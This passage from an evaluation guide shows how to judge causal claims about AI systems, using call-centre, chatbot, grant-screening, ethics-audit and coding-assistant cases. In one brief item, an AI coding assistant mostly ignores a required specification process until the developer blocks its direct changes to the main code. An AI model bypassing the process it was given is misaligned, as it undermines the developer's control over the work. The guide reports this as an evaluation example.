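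| Fewer callers complain about wrong information | These complaints fell from 45 a month to 28, counted under the same rule | The same two causes, or a change in how clerks sort complaints |

The sample includes only handlers who worked there in both periods, so better answers from new recruits can't explain the improvement. The error rate stayed the same on topics the assistant does not cover. If extra staff had given everyone more time to answer carefully, errors should have fallen on those topics too. Complaints about waiting fell only from 30 to 28 a month, and complaints about the form from 10 to 9, which suggests that neither the staff nor the form had a large separate effect. The form could still have helped the assistant.

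The managers can also check whether the assistant's effect could be large enough. Suppose the centre takes 8,000 calls a month on the topics it covers, and 4 per cent of callers who get a wrong answer complain. The error rate fell by 5 percentage points, from 12 to 7 per cent, so the expected fall in complaints is

8,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 16 a month.

This is close to the observed fall of 17 in complaints about wrong information. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the error rate runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the expected fall could be from about 3 to 29. That range would be wider if it included the uncertainty about the 4 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the assistant caused the whole improvement in answers. It therefore shows that the theory is plausible but doesn't measure the assistant's effect.

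### Context, mechanism and outcome

The managers' claim is weakest where the assistant and the new staff could both explain better answers, so they look there for more evidence. *Realist evaluation* can help, because it asks for whom a programme works and under what circumstances. Evaluators write each hypothesis in the form

context + mechanism = outcome.

The hypothesis is that, in a certain context, the programme sets off a mechanism that produces the outcome, so the plus sign does not mean addition. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* describes a mechanism as people's reasoning and choices when they face a policy. A handler's decision to check the assistant's reply before answering is therefore a mechanism, but the assistant itself is not.

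One hypothesis for the call centre is that handlers have time in quiet hours (context) to check the assistant's reply (mechanism), so they give fewer wrong answers (outcome). In busy hours they would answer from memory and the assistant would make little difference, so the improvement should be largest in quiet hours. If the new staff caused the improvement by relieving pressure, it should instead be largest in busy hours, when the pressure was greatest.

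Suppose half of the 800 sampled calls came from quiet hours, and wrong answers fell from 24 in 200 to 8 in 200 in quiet hours but only from 24 to 20 in busy hours. This pattern supports the claim that the assistant reduced errors. However, if the true improvement were the same at all hours, chance would produce a difference at least this large between quiet and busy hours about one time in seven. More recordings would help, as would logs showing that handlers rarely open the assistant's replies when the centre is busy.

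Evaluators should write down such hypotheses before they look at the results, so that they don't invent a mechanism to explain whichever difference is largest.

With this evidence, the managers could reasonably report: "Recorded complaints fell by 30 a month. The new recording rule accounts for about 10 of the 30. The assistant probably contributed to the fall by helping handlers give fewer wrong answers, but we do not know how many of the other 20 are due to it."

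### HM Treasury's chatbot example

The AI guidance has its own contribution analysis, also of an invented case. A government department replaces its website's old chatbot, which suggested links by searching for words, with one based on a language model. The department had overhauled the whole website two months earlier. After the new chatbot arrives, users report being more satisfied and calls to the help centre fall.

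The evaluators find that users contact the new chatbot more often than the old one, and that few users object to AI in public services. Some users prefer conversation and others prefer written guidance. Satisfaction rose a little after the overhaul and more after the new chatbot was introduced. The website team adds that people no longer have to click through to another page, and published research links fewer clicks to greater use.

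According to HM Treasury's evaluators, the evidence supports the claim that the chatbot "contributed to improvements in user satisfaction and reduced the number of calls". They think the other improvements to the website are unlikely to fully explain the changes.

The claim about satisfaction is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't address a rival explanation. The department never updated the old chatbot with the new information on the website. Users may have preferred the new chatbot because it was up to date, in which case updating the old one might have worked as well. The evaluators could test this by comparing satisfaction on topics where the information had changed with satisfaction on topics where it hadn't.

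The evidence about calls is weaker. The evaluators compare the effects of the overhaul and the chatbot only for satisfaction, and they don't report whether people who used the chatbot were less likely to call. Yet "reduced the number of calls" is the more definite claim. They also conclude that more users received the information they needed, but they don't report measuring this. The call-centre managers have a better basis for their claim because they checked the answers.

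### When the evidence confirms the programme's own theory

Critics object that theory-based studies tend to find what a programme's designers expected. The designers usually help write the theory, and the evaluators then look for evidence of each step. Most steps are easy to confirm even if the programme doesn't work.

Suppose a theory has four steps, and the evaluators have a 0.95 probability of finding evidence for each step if the programme works and a 0.8 probability if it doesn't. If the findings are independent, the probability of confirming all four is 0.95⁴ = 0.81 if the programme works and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if it doesn't. Confirming all four steps therefore only doubles the odds that the programme works. An evaluator who started with a probability of 0.5 should raise it to about 0.67, although a report that confirmed every step would look much more convincing than that.

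Some supporters of the method accept part of this criticism. Delahais and Toulemonde, quoted by Nielsen and Lemire, wrote in 2012 that people often challenge theory-based evaluations for lacking rigour about causes. They thought contribution analysis could change that view because others can follow and check its steps. But it took so much work that they could promise a rigorous analysis of only a few causal questions.

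The guidance suggests several safeguards. Evaluators can write a *negative programme theory*, which lists the reasons each step might fail. In a *pre-mortem*, participants imagine that the programme has already failed and suggest why. In *contribution tracing*, evaluators and the people involved agree on what evidence would support or undermine the claim, then use Bayesian updating to state their confidence in it. "Critical friends" challenge the claim during testing.

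These safeguards work best when the critics have no stake in the result and the evaluators look for evidence they would expect to find if the programme had failed. In the call centre, the topics the assistant doesn't cover provided such a test, because an equal fall in errors there would have been evidence against the assistant having reduced them.

Evaluators can also publish their plan before they collect or analyse outcome data, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient outcome unnoticed. UK government departments must list their evaluations on a public registry, but the registry requires only minimal detail. Publishing the plan is good practice, though smaller studies may publish only a short version. Evaluators can change the plan later if they explain why. Publication doesn't stop evaluators from planning to look only for confirming evidence.

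The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* notes that as contribution analysis has spread, its users have become less certain which claims it supports and how to assess its quality. Nielsen and Lemire call for quality standards.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

A 2022 study by Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi shows how useful a single case can be without a claim about effects. They followed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its AI. Such an audit checks whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with ethical principles.

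Researchers observed and analysed AstraZeneca's internal activities and found that its main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation. The company had to apply the same standards across decentralised units, decide what the audit covered, communicate the changes to staff and measure the results. Earlier research had focused on metrics and tools for auditing.

A year of observation is good evidence for the descriptive claim that AstraZeneca faced these difficulties. The claim that decentralisation made common standards harder to apply is causal. It is plausible because observers can see where units disagree, but the study had no centralised company for comparison. Mökander and Floridi also suggest that large multinational companies in general face such difficulties, but confirming this would require evidence from other companies.

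The study does not show that the audit made AstraZeneca's AI more ethical. Showing this would require a measure of the company's conduct and some idea of how that conduct would have changed without the audit. Measuring results was one of the company's difficulties.

### One developer and an AI coding assistant

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026), a report about a single developer, makes stronger causal claims. It describes how Weber built an exam-grading program with an AI assistant that wrote all the code. The first version took three working days, and she used the program to grade a real exam with 27 students.

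The report labels its interpretations as observed, interpreted, predicted or conjectural, and links incidents to records such as the code's change history. This helps readers see that support for its causal claims varies widely.

- One of the best supported is about a login failure. The server rejected a password because the software treated dollar signs in its stored form as the start of a variable name. Doubling the dollar signs was part of the fix. The mechanism is well understood and predicts this failure, so "caused" is a fair word.
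- The claim that a technical barrier made the assistant follow the rules is weaker. On one day, only 5 of 39 code changes had the written specification that the process required. After Weber blocked the assistant from changing the main version directly, 22 of 27 did. The barrier probably helped, but she had also just seen the rules fail and may have supervised more closely. The researchers call this comparison anecdotal.
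- The main claim is that checking the results, rather than writing code, became what limited progress. This implies that faster or better checking would have sped up the project more than faster coding would. The report gives no breakdown of working time that could test this.

Weber and colleagues argue that their case is a hard test of the main claim. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so checking was as easy as it could be, yet it still limited progress. But they also explain that the problem was mainly neglect, because nobody ran the easy checks that were available. Neglect needs a different remedy from a shortage of checks.

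The researchers chose incidents that had changed their process or involved defects that the automated tests missed. Those incidents show that tests can miss serious defects, but not what share of defects they miss. A second project had similar results, but it involved the same developer and assistant. The researchers say it supports their findings but does not replicate them.

### Choosing words for causal claims

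A report should use the strongest wording that its evidence supports, and no stronger.

| Wording | Evidence it requires | Example from the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| "was observed" | Reliable records, with any change in how they were made stated | "A fall in recorded complaints from 120 to 90 a month was observed. The recording rule changed in the same month." |
| "is consistent with" | The explanation predicts the evidence, though others may predict it too | "The fall is consistent with an effect of the assistant, the staff, the form or the recording rule." |
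| "contributed to" | Evidence for each step, tests that could have gone against the claim, a check of rival causes, and reason to think the outcome would have been different without this cause | "The assistant probably contributed to the fall by reducing wrong answers." |
| "caused a change of this size" | A credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise, preferably from random assignment, with its margin of error | "In a randomised trial, the assistant reduced complaints by 15 a month (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 25)." |

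The figures in the last row are invented, and the managers could make such a claim only after a trial. Words such as "reduced", "led to" and "thanks to" also make a sentence a causal claim, even without the word "caused". "Probably" can express doubt about a claim but can't replace evidence for it.

Even a randomised trial doesn't justify every causal claim in its report. In another invented example in the AI guidance, an AI system flags suspicious grant applications. Officers with the system reject 10 per cent of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5 per cent of a similar number. HM Treasury attributes the 1,000 extra rejections to the system, which is reasonable because officers were randomly assigned to use it or not.

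The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, but officers using the system reject twice as many applications, so the evidence points to more wrongful rejections. If 4 per cent of rejections are wrong, officers make 40 mistakes in 1,000 rejections without the system and 80 in 2,000 with it. HM Treasury instead takes the equal shares to suggest that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. The system may still be worthwhile, because it also catches more ineligible applications.

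Readers of any report on a single case can ask:

- Is the claim about this system, this organisation or others like them, and how many independent instances of that unit did the evaluators study?
- What else changed at the same time, including the way people recorded the outcome?
- What does the report compare the outcome with, and why would that comparison show what would otherwise have happened?
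- Which version of the AI system did people use, and did it change during the study?
- Did the evaluators measure each step in the theory, or did they assume some of them?
- What result would have counted against the explanation, and did they look for it?
- Who proposed the theory, chose the records and approved the report, and what did they stand to gain?
- Do the summary and the press release use stronger words than the results section?
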